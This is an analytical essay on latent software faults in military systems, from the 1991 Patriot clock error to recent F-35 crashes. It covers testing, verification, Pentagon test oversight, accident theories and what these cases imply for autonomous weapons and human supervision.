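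Regression tests would not necessarily have caught the Patriot fault, even though a software change probably introduced it. The range gate shifted by only seven metres in the first hour, so short tests would still have passed. Regression tests check behaviour somebody has already thought to test, and nobody had tested long runs. They would not have caught the GPS fault either, because the old tests used the old message.

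### Proofs and independently written programs

Testing checks a program only on the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every permitted input.

The Patriot's engineers could have tried to prove that the calculated interval between two radar pulses was always within a thousandth of a second of the true one. If Skeel's explanation is right, the error equals the running time multiplied by 2^-20, which exceeds a thousandth of a second after about 17 minutes. The proof would have failed, and the engineers would have seen why. Proofs that an F-22's calculated speed never exceeded a plausible maximum, or that the corrections at Hill never exceeded a safe total, would also have failed.

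But a proof is only as good as its specification and assumptions. If the Patriot engineers had assumed that no battery ran for more than 8 hours, and required only that the target stay inside the range gate, a proof would have succeeded. The Eielson software applied its rule correctly, so a proof of that would have succeeded too. If Trimble misread the GPS interface document, a proof based on that reading would have repeated the mistake.

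Formal verification also takes a lot of work. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes the verification of a small operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. The F-22 had 1.7 million lines of code. Engineers therefore usually have to limit proofs to small, critical parts of a program, and the Patriot's time calculation would have been a good candidate.

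Another approach is to have separate teams write programs to the same specification, then run the programs together and use the majority output. This works well if the programs fail independently. If three such programs each fail on 1 case in 1,000, two or more will fail together on only about 3 cases in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases. Six programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times the number expected if they had failed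 independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

The programmers had worked separately, but some parts of the problem were hard for all of them. Supporters of the method objected that the students had not followed a strict enough development process. The experiment shows that designers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of separate programs. But a later analysis of the same 27 programs found that groups of three voting together still failed much less often on average than single programs. Butler and Finelli add that testers cannot confirm that programs fail independently when failure rates are very low, because this would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

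The experiment also shows the limits of acceptance testing. The worst program failed on nearly 1 percent of the million cases. Passing 200 tests gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 percent, so the tests could not reliably exclude that program.

A separately written program in the F-22's second navigation unit might well have kept working when the aircraft crossed the date line, since the mistake is easy to avoid. But a second program would have cost nearly as much to write as the first, and both would have needed maintenance for decades. If the weakness at Hill or Eielson was in the specification, separate programs would have been less likely to help there, because each team would have followed the same specification.

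### Staged updates

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if it is faulty, and deploying the F-22s in stages would also have helped. If the Air Force had first sent one F-22 across the date line with a tanker, it would have discovered the fault with one fighter at risk instead of six.

Small trials are unlikely to reveal faults that are triggered by chance. If ten aircraft each fly a new version for 100 hours, and it has a fault that appears five times in a million hours, the chance of seeing a failure is 0.5 percent. Staging the change was also harder for GPS, because the satellites broadcast to every receiver. The Air Force might still have warned users, sent the new message briefly, and then gone back to the old one to see who had lost their signal. At Dhahran, staging would only have delayed a correction that was already late.

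### What current US rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules for testing autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets a person has selected. It probably would not have applied to most of the faults described here, since an Osprey's flight controls or an F-22's navigation unit do not make the aircraft an autonomous weapon.

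The directive requires these weapons to go through "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing, during development and in operational conditions. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. Together with training and procedures, these checks and tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop and ask an operator. It must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

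The directive also requires the armed services to test any change they make after the first round of operational testing. With the Pentagon's testing and engineering officials, they must also watch for changes in a weapon's design or operating environment that call for more tests. A monitoring rule like this would have been useful in 1990, when the Patriot went from short stays in Europe to continuous duty in the Gulf.

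Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, missions, targets or operating environments, it may need both approvals again. The exceptions include weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify. These exceptions apply only to senior review, so exempt weapons must still be tested.

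The phrase "sufficient confidence" doesn't specify a number, but the directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. If officials set a threshold as strict as the Osprey's, testers could not show by testing alone that a weapon met it. Programs that learn from data bring further difficulties.

The directive did not change in 2025. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* confirms that the last update was in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The revision was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The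 deadline was 3 September, and no news of a revised directive seems to have appeared by early October, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity.

### The Pentagon's test office since 2025

The directive requires DOT&E to oversee standards for realistic testing, evaluate whether the weapons on its oversight list have met them, and approve the test plans for major programmes. The office now has far fewer people to do this.

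On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian workforce and eliminate any functions that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the figures from a GAO review. The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 positions, 64 percent fewer than before the order. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021.

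Some of that fall was harmless, because programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. In other cases the office decided a programme no longer needed its oversight. The remaining staff told GAO they were responsible for more weapons than before, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. The reorganisation also closed two divisions, one covering missile defence and space and the other emerging technologies. New units for cyber and space took on part of this work.

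Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he defended a wider overhaul of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops are also in danger when new weapons arrive late. The delay in getting the Patriot correction to Dhahran is an example. But weaker testing also increases operational risk, because a latent fault that testers miss goes into service with the weapon.

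GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines whether Congress needs to require DOT&E to oversee "middle tier" programmes, a faster route for developing and fielding weapons. By February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110. GAO reports that DOT&E staff worried the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing of autonomous weapons on any route, but when a service tests its own weapon without DOT&E, nobody independent checks the work.

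GAO auditors concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). They identified a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not report a case of this happening. It may be too early to see one, since the Osprey fault went unnoticed for more than four years. In separate work on test policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly during development. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

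The public can also see less of the office's work. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) found in August that DOT&E had removed its annual reports from public view, including material that had been available for years. Readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to piece together American vulnerabilities from the reports. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders learned about the F-35's regression failures and the Air Force's delay in testing older GPS receivers through these reports. Two members of Congress have demanded an explanation, and the law requires the office to publish the reports online.

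Some testing of autonomous systems may move elsewhere. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a new office for unmanned systems as the body to watch for development testing, and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If the task force takes on all three, it will be responsible both for deploying autonomous weapons and for finding faults that could delay their deployment.

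## Were these accidents inevitable?

Simple tests could have exposed most of these faults, which suggests that the accidents were avoidable. Scholars disagree about whether such accidents can be prevented. Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have accidents however careful people are, while other researchers replied that certain organisations manage to avoid them. Jeffrey Ding thinks both sides start their analysis too late, because armed forces and their contractors make many of the important decisions while still developing the software.

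### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, traces the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own. When all four occurred together, the operators received readings that were correct but misleading. They followed their training, which made the situation worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

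Perrow distinguished normal accidents, in which an unforeseeable combination of failures causes the harm, from component failure accidents, in which a part fails and the consequences follow in an order that people can understand. The part can be equipment, a design, a procedure or an operator. Perrow thought that component failure accidents were preventable and far more common than normal accidents.

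The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He argued that trouble is also likely because people in large organisations can take in only part of what is going on, and because groups within them protect their own interests, so lessons from accidents get lost. He also argued that backups and safety devices can do more harm than good.

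High-reliability researchers started from organisations with good records. *Organizing for Reliability* describes groups, including air traffic controllers and the crews of two aircraft carriers, that ran risky operations under time pressure and "in the best cases were nearly error free". *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) lists the qualities these researchers consider important: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to accept simple explanations, attention to daily operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to experience.

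Leveson and colleagues think neither side defined its terms carefully enough to settle the argument. Perrow rated whole industries for complexity and coupling. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated much lower, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

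The high-reliability studies have a similar weakness. Air traffic control is safe largely because controllers keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes. This makes it a loosely coupled system, so its good record does not show that an organisation can run a tightly coupled one safely. The aircraft carriers in these studies also operated in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft.

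Leveson and colleagues would instead examine the design of each system, since engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple its parts. The accidents described here support this approach, because a single rating for "aircraft" would hide differences even between two fighters. The F-22 pilots had hours to get home, while the F-35 pilot at Hill had seven seconds between the first warning and ejecting.

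### Which cases fit Perrow's theory

The last column of this table applies Perrow's distinction to each case. The classifications are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Case | What failed | Time to respond | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | A time calculation | Two weeks after the Israeli data arrived, but only seconds once the Scud was in view | Component failure |
| Osprey, 2000 | A hydraulic line and the software's response to a reset | 30 seconds | Normal accident |
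| F-22, 2007 | Probably the handling of longitude | Hours | Component failure |
| GPS receivers, 2010 | The receivers' check of a new message | Weeks | Component failure |
| F-35 at Hill, 2022 | The smoothing of air data | 7 seconds | Unclear |
| F-35 at Eielson, 2025 | Hydraulic fluid and the rule for choosing a control law | More than an hour, then seconds | Some of each |
| YFQ-42A, 2026 | The autopilot's calculation of weight and balance | Unknown | Probably component failure |

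The Osprey fits the theory best. Pilots in a simulator could fly the aircraft after the hydraulic failure alone, and nobody had noticed the reset causing any harm by itself. The combination destroyed the aircraft within 30 seconds. The crew made things worse by following their training, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

Even so, the crash doesn't fit Perrow's theory perfectly, because designers can fail to anticipate a problem that they could have foreseen. The flight manual told crews to press the button after a hydraulic failure, so Boeing had good reason to test that combination. Perrow's purest cases also involve no serious mistakes and no pressure to speed up production, whereas some of the squadron's pilots alleged that such pressure had contributed to this crash.

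The F-22 failure looks like a simple case of a missed test. There was probably only one fault, and its trigger was crossing the International Date Line, which was on the planned route.

Perrow, whom CNAS quotes, wrote of the interaction of "multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence". The GPS failure occurred only when new ground software was used with old receivers, but it did follow a direct sequence, because the ground stations' messages are supposed to reach the receivers. The Osprey's reset, by contrast, was never supposed to move the rotors after a hydraulic failure.

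The distinction is harder to apply inside a program. The air data program at Hill can be counted as one badly designed part, or as several harmless smoothing corrections that interacted to produce a dangerous total. Dhahran raises the same problem. On Skeel's account, either way of converting the time would have been safe if the programmers had used it everywhere, and the error came from mixing the two. Almost any coding fault looks like an interaction if the code is divided into small enough pieces. It therefore makes more sense to treat the whole program as the part, which makes Dhahran a component failure.

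At Eielson, a landing gear problem affected the flight controls, a link few people would expect. But all the stuck struts had the same cause, water in their fluid, and Lockheed Martin had already warned that false readings from the landing gear could make the jet hard to control.

People also use "normal accident" more loosely than Perrow did. Scharre's CNAS report lists the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. *Accidents, Normal* excludes *Challenger*, along with the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal chemical disaster, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. By that standard, perhaps none of the seven cases here is a normal accident.

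The evidence better supports Sagan's warning that safety devices can themselves cause accidents. The Osprey's reset was part of a recovery procedure. At Hill, the software lost control of the jet while switching between a probe and its backup. Leveson and colleagues accept that backups add complexity, but point out that engineers can often remove a hazard instead, sometimes by simplifying the design. For example, Ladkin suggests that the Patriot should have stored time in a more suitable form.

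### Whether better organisations could have prevented them

High-reliability research helps to explain Dhahran. The Israeli recordings had given the Patriot Project Office an early sign of trouble. Officials who were preoccupied with failure and attentive to daily operations would probably have asked how long American crews ran their batteries, and could then have told every crew to restart them.

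The Osprey programme also had a chance to learn from the partial loss of hydraulic power in February 2000. Somebody could have asked what would have happened if the pilot had had time to complete the emergency procedure. That would have taken unusual curiosity about an incident that had ended well, but high-reliability researchers recommend that kind of curiosity.

Eielson is a harder case for them. The pilot deferred to expertise by spending 50 minutes on a call with the manufacturer's engineers, and following their advice led to the crash. The engineers' expertise was not enough without the warning in their company's own newsletter.

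Nobody had noticed a milder failure before the F-22, GPS and Hill failures, so people had little to learn from beforehand. Mechanical parts often leak or rattle before they break, but a latent software fault may have no noticeable effect until it causes a complete failure. An organisation that depends on small failures for its lessons will therefore miss some software faults, however well it learns.

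High-reliability researchers also value front-line workers who depart from a bad rule when safety requires it. These cases give that idea mixed support. The Osprey crew would have been safer if they had stopped following the procedure, but the F-35s at Hill normally landed closer together than the rule for light winds allowed, which exposed the jet to the wake. The pilots in both accidents could not have known how the software would respond, so experience was a poor guide to which rules they could safely ignore.

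### Ding's explanation

In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that the development process deserves more attention. The US military has often used a "waterfall" process, in which developers complete the requirements, design, programming and testing in order. Service members who will use the system may not give their views until testing, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays and to leave some weaknesses undiscovered and some known problems unfixed. He calls this explanation "software development lifecycle theory".

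Ding worked out what to expect under each of the three explanations, such as whose decisions mattered and when they made them. He then compared these expectations with the records of three accidents and one success. His sources included declassified documents and interviews with people who had built or tested the systems. The strongest evidence for his theory would be a known flaw that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been overcome with more training. He chose accidents that other writers had already blamed on complexity or poorly trained crews, which makes the cases a harder test of his theory.

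The earliest case is from 1988, when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew had to work it out by comparing readings. Matt Jaffe, who had worked on Aegis for the contractor RCA in the 1970s, told Ding that he had argued for an indicator showing this rate. He also recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours.

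This is good evidence that the contractor knew about the problem early, though it relies partly on what one engineer remembered nearly 50 years later. Jaffe acknowledged that his managers had some sound objections, including that operators might get too much information.

Ding's second case is the Patriot's friendly fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. Training exercises had already shown that the Patriot was bad at recognising friendly aircraft, and a Defense Science Board task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed this. Ding accepts that normal accident theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown better, because radars operating close together may have created a false missile track.

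The third accident is the *McCain* collision. Ding found that when the Navy modernised the ship's navigation controls, it had not consulted its own specialists in how people use equipment. After the collision, the Navy surveyed crews, who overwhelmingly preferred physical controls to touch screens.

For contrast, Ding examined the software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, had developed it by repeatedly testing it with users. The evacuation's 2,627 flights in 17 days strained the software, which began to have trouble loading. Within 12 hours, engineers added computing capacity and made the display more compact. They tested the changes on a separate copy of the software while liaison officers passed on what users needed.

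The Kabul case shows that close contact with users can make repairs much faster. It is weaker evidence that such contact prevents accidents, because the software did partly fail. Twelve hours is also a reasonable time to repair a scheduling program, but a crew facing a Scud has only seconds. Ding acknowledges that Kabul was one mission with different consequences from his other cases, and that continuous changes may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control. His sample also contains no waterfall project with a good safety record, so it cannot show how much the waterfall process raises the risk of accidents.

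GAO's 1992 review of 15 military systems provides some independent support for his emphasis on early decisions. GAO called defining requirements a recurring problem. Some requirements were unclear or kept changing, and some systems were too inflexible to adapt to the changes.

### Ding's argument about Dhahran

Ding uses the Dhahran accident to introduce his theory, though it is not one of his four cases. He argues that the accident was not "normal", even though the Patriot was complex and tightly coupled, because specialists understood the cause and had already written a correction. He blames a disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who developed its software.

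Ding is right that Dhahran was not a normal accident, but his reason, that the fault was understood, is not quite Perrow's. Known faults can still contribute to a normal accident, as three did at Three Mile Island. Dhahran does not meet Perrow's definition because the error passed directly from the clock to the range gate to the lost target. The fault was also only partly understood, since the project office had not worked out that a battery would lose its targets after about 20 hours.

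Ding then overstates the case by claiming that the Army could not have prevented the failure by improving its culture and structure. If the Army had paid closer attention to how crews were using the system, it might have sent a useful warning without changing the contract or the code.

Ding also says that the specialists gave the correction low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. GAO attributes the vague warning to that assumption and the late delivery to wartime transport. Ding may still be partly right, since the project office had not considered the change significant.

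### Six changes in one war

The Patriot's history raises a problem for Ding's preferred remedy, developing software in short cycles with frequent user feedback. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, relying partly on reports from crews. If Skeel is right, one of these rapid changes was incomplete and created the dangerous error. A slower process might have given programmers time to find every place that needed the new conversion, but it would also have left the Patriot less able to engage Iraq's Scuds.

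Ding could reply that rapid change is only part of what he recommends. Kessel Run's engineers tested their changes on a copy and could talk directly to users. The Patriot programmers were patching code that was about 20 years old during a war, for a weapon whose basic design they could no longer change. The crews' reports also seem to have been mainly about how Scuds behaved, but the programmers needed to know that some crews were leaving their computers on for days.

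This reply is fairly convincing, because anyone who knew about the long running times would have had a reason to test for them. But it includes the concession that short cycles are not safer in themselves. Every change is another chance to leave something half finished, so frequent releases need realistic tests as well as feedback.

Consulting soldiers earlier might not have helped. Patriot crews in the 1980s were preparing for a war in Europe and would probably have told the designers that they expected to run a battery at one site for a few hours. That expectation changed only in the Gulf. Ding accepts that users cannot foresee every situation, so his argument is strongest when feedback continues after a weapon enters service.

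Ding's theory fits the *Vincennes* and the *McCain* best because their crews struggled with displays and controls they used every day. It also helps explain some of the other cases. Pilots could have helped Boeing test the Osprey's emergency procedure, and F-35 pilots could have told designers how often they flew through wakes. But users have much less to complain about when a fault stays hidden until a rare condition occurs, and F-22 pilots had no reason to know how the navigation unit stored longitude. At Eielson, the manufacturer already knew about the unreliable switches, and the difficulty was getting that knowledge to the people who needed it.

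### What "inevitable" can mean

Scharre uses "inevitable" to mean that an accident is unlikely on any one occasion but almost certain over a long enough time. The 2003 Patriot shootdowns are his example. CNAS reports that 60 batteries were deployed during an invasion in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. That allows up to 60 × 41,000 = 2.46 million pairings of a battery with a friendly flight. If each pairing had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a mistaken shot, the chance of at least one would be

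1 − e^(−2.46) ≈ 91 percent.

Not every battery could detect every aircraft, so the figure is only illustrative. The reasoning is sound, but it applies to any risk that people take often enough, even crossing a road, so it does not show that complexity makes accidents inevitable. It also depends on the risk staying the same, whereas a software fault stops causing failures once engineers have removed it from every copy.

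Complexity matters more when one asks whether engineers can find every fault. Suppose that a program has 100 faults and that testing has a 97 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. Any particular fault has only a 3 percent chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95 percent.

To have an even chance of catching all 100 faults, testers would need about a 99.3 percent chance of catching each one. Real faults are not equally easy to find, and nobody knows how many a program contains. Still, the calculation shows how it can be nearly certain that some fault will survive even though each one was avoidable. Perrow is right to expect surviving faults in large programs, and the investigators who identified a specific missing test were also right.

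A fault that remains in a system does not have to cause an accident. *Accidents, Normal* reports that after Bhopal, the US government counted 17 US chemical releases over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing each time. The F-22 pilots were fortunate in the same way, because they had tankers to follow and the weather was clear enough to see them.

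Perrow wanted society to abandon the most dangerous systems or redesign them so that failures could not spread so quickly. Redesign can help even when nobody knows which faults remain. The Osprey's software, for example, could have limited how sharply a reset moved the rotors. At Dhahran, an order to restart the system regularly would have been enough to prevent the failure.

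## What carries over to autonomous weapons

No weapon chose a target by itself in any of the seven failures, so using them as a warning about autonomous weapons is an argument by analogy. The analogy is stronger in some respects than in others.

Paul Scharre makes the argument from precedent in his CNAS report, although the F-22s are the only one of the seven cases he uses. His reasoning is roughly this:

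1. Complex software enters service with faults that no test has found.
2. War puts weapons into conditions that their designers did not foresee, partly because an enemy is trying to create them.
3. Identical copies of a program have identical faults.
4. An autonomous weapon that fails can keep attacking until a person stops it or it runs out of ammunition.

He concludes that a force with many such weapons risks making many mistaken attacks at once, on civilians or its own troops.

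### Which premises the cases support

The cases strongly support the claim that faults survive testing. According to a 2004 programming handbook cited by Scharre, programmers typically make 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has sometimes reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. At the lower rates, the F-22's 1.7 million lines would contain 170 to 850 errors, and the F-35's 20 million would contain 2,000 to 10,000. The estimate is crude, and most of the errors would be harmless. NASA reportedly reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines and took teams of engineers a great deal of work.

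The claim that identical copies of a system can fail together is just as well supported. Six F-22s lost their navigation on the same flight, and one change to the GPS ground software affected thousands of receivers.

The cases only partly support the claim about war. They show that conditions change in ways designers do not expect, but only Dhahran happened in combat, and no enemy set out to trigger any of the faults. Iraq's attacks kept the Patriot batteries running for so long, but there is no sign that Iraq knew about the clock fault. The GPS fault was in a component meant to protect against false signals from an enemy, but it occurred without any enemy involvement.

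An enemy could make a rare trigger common, which limits what these cases can show. A fault that occurs by chance once in 100,000 hours is a small risk only if nobody can trigger it deliberately. The enemy would first have to find the fault, which the weapon's own engineers failed to do, but it could do this without the code by watching how the weapon reacts to different situations. It could then recreate whatever made the weapon malfunction. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking".

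The cases give the least support to the premise that harm continues until a person steps in. At Dhahran and Hill, people had too little time to intervene, but each failure was over in seconds. None of the cases shows a weapon doing more and more damage while its operators try to regain control.

### Failing to fire and firing at the wrong target

UNIDIR points out that a system that fails may continue to operate "in a very altered way". At Dhahran, Alpha Battery was running but did not fire. With autonomous weapons, people fear the opposite accident, in which the weapon fires at something it should not.

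None of the seven cases shows this. The Army suspended its GPS-guided Excalibur shells only as a precaution. The air strike in Afghanistan comes closer, because a handheld receiver supplied its own position as the target, but a soldier had chosen the intended target and pressed the button.

Still, an ordinary latent fault could plausibly cause either failure. Suppose a commander confines an autonomous weapon to a strip of ocean two degrees wide, from 179° east to 179° west. The program stores the limits as +179 and −179, puts the smaller number first, and permits an attack if the target's longitude is between them. It would reject every target inside the strip and accept targets across the other 358 degrees of longitude, provided they were within the permitted latitudes. The same code would work correctly for any area that did not cross the date line. Many American autonomous weapons will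 need a check of this kind, because Directive 3000.09 requires them to keep their attacks within the intended area.

The closest precedents are the Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the first, in which a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen. The electronic system meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay and had a poor picture of the airspace.

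The Army had also prepared for heavier missile attacks than it faced. Heavy attacks would have justified letting the system act quickly with little human checking. In the first 30 days, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

The proportion of missiles to friendly flights changes how far a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose the system recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, an invented rate. With 1,000 missile attacks and 1,000 friendly flights, it would raise 1,001 alarms, only one of them false. With nine attacks and 41,000 flights, it would raise 50 alarms, of which 41 (82 percent) would be false. A crew that trusted the alarms would usually be wrong in the second case, even though the software was the same.

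Accounts of the second shootdown conflict. Larry Lewis's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), a paper for the American research organisation CNA, states that the Patriot misidentified an F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and that the operator approved the shot despite contrary information. CNAS reports that the radar showed a false missile track, and that the operator brought the battery to "ready" without realising that it was in an automatic mode and would fire at once.

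In a 2026 policy paper, ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human control over lethal decisions, gives much the same account as CNAS. It adds that after the first shootdown the Army had put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. If so, the safeguard helped cause the next accident, because the operator thought that step was only a preparation. Both accounts draw on John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the Army study the incidents, so they are not independent. His involvement makes this version more likely than Lewis's, but not certain.

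Neither shootdown is a good example of a latent fault, because Patriot batteries had already "fired" on friendly aircraft repeatedly in training. The seven cases show the effects of latent software faults, and the shootdowns show a highly automated weapon hitting the wrong targets, but none of these events clearly shows both.

That gap is only weak evidence that such an accident is unlikely. When Scharre wrote in 2016, few weapons outside air and missile defence chose their own targets, so there had been few opportunities for such an accident. An attack on the wrong target is also easier to miss than an aircraft crash. The Patriot had no way to detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft, and people found out because the aircraft and crew were their own. If a weapon destroyed a civilian lorry far behind enemy lines, the force that launched it might never know.

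The two kinds of failure also require different design choices. For many machines, stopping is the safe response to doubt, but a Patriot battery that holds its fire may leave a barracks undefended. Lewis, as Brookings reports, suggests accepting more risk to machines. An uncrewed aircraft could move closer to check a possible threat instead of firing at once in self-defence. This is sensible when only the weapon is at risk, but it would not have helped at Dhahran.

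The Army's compromise depends on the type of target. By 2020, its manual required a person to decide whether to fire at aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, while crews typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The weakness of this rule is that it relies on the computer's classification, and the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The Army says it has corrected the problems behind the shootdowns, which may make the same mistake much less likely. But if a battery misclassified an aircraft that way again, the rule would allow it to fire automatically.

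### People as the fallback

Scharre's main remedy is to keep a person in a position to stop the weapon. He accepts that people failed to prevent either shootdown in 2003, but credits them with preventing more. He thinks a fully autonomous Patriot would probably not have met the unusual conditions of the F/A-18 shootdown again, but could have mistaken other aircraft for missiles, as it had the Tornado. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible because thousands of friendly flights were still to come.

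The cases only partly support relying on people to prevent harm. People had time to do so in the F-22 and GPS failures, but not at Dhahran or Hill. The Osprey crew and the engineers advising the pilot at Eielson did what seemed right but made things worse.

More time would have helped some of these people, but an incident that CNAS describes shows that time is not all that matters. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E were guiding a bomb by camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field.

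The man guiding the bomb had about nine seconds, not much longer than the pilot at Hill. But he was already steering it, he could see where it was going, and it responded to his commands. The pilot at Hill had no indication of what the software was doing, and the jet did not respond properly when he moved the stick.

People can also use knowledge that nobody has put into a program. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a surprise attack with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. The system's satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Scharre uses this as an example of human judgement preventing a disaster. It is a good example, although the outcome depended on one officer's doubts, and another officer might have followed his instructions.

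UNIDIR is more sceptical about human supervision, arguing that automation can make a person's job harder, especially when the machine acts without an immediate instruction, its user only partly understands how it works, and it gives little sign of what it will do next. All three conditions were present at Hill. The same would apply to an operator supervising several autonomous weapons, who would also have to notice which one was misbehaving.

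ARI proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. It cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and gain little after about seven. At least some of this research is about drivers of automated cars, so the figures may not apply to soldiers watching a radar display.

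ARI relies heavily on the 2003 shootdowns as evidence, but its proposal exempts defensive systems that have to react immediately, which would probably include the Patriot. It also says that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless when a crew has ten seconds or less, which makes its five-second waiting period seem too short. ARI describes the five seconds as a minimum and accepts that operators also need training and a clear display. A waiting period would still be useful for a weapon attacking a parked vehicle, where a few seconds' delay would be a minor drawback.

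### Written and learned software

The Patriot's computer in 1991 followed instructions that programmers had written. Many newer military systems use machine learning, in which engineers give a program many examples and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until the program usually gives the right answer. No programmer writes the rule that the resulting trained model applies, and the engineers who trained it may be unable to state that rule.

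ARI argues that this is a fundamental change. Engineers could trace a failure in an older weapon because a given input produced a given output for reasons they could find in the code. The cases largely support this. GAO's auditors found the instructions behind the Patriot's error, investigators reproduced the Hill failure in a simulator, and the military traced the GPS fault in less than two weeks. Some causes remain secret because the services and manufacturers chose not to publish them.

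A trained model's answers come from many parameters acting together, so a wrong answer may not be caused by a single faulty line of code. The usual remedy is to retrain the model with more examples, but this changes the parameters and can also change answers that were already right.

A very small invented model shows how. It gives each radar track a score for speed and a score for steepness of descent, and calculates

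2 × speed + steepness.

Suppose a model multiplies a track's speed score by 2, adds its steepness score, and labels the track a missile if the total is more than 10. A friendly jet with a speed score of 4 and a steepness score of 3 gets 11, so the model wrongly labels it a missile. If retraining reduces the speed multiplier from 2 to 1.5, the jet gets 9 and is labeled correctly. But the total for a real missile with a speed score of 5 and a steepness score of 1 drops from 11 to 8.5, so the model now misses it.

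| Track | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly jet (speed 4, steepness 3) | 11, labelled a missile | 9, not labelled a missile |
| Enemy missile (speed 5, steepness 1) | 11, labelled a missile | 8.5, not labelled a missile |

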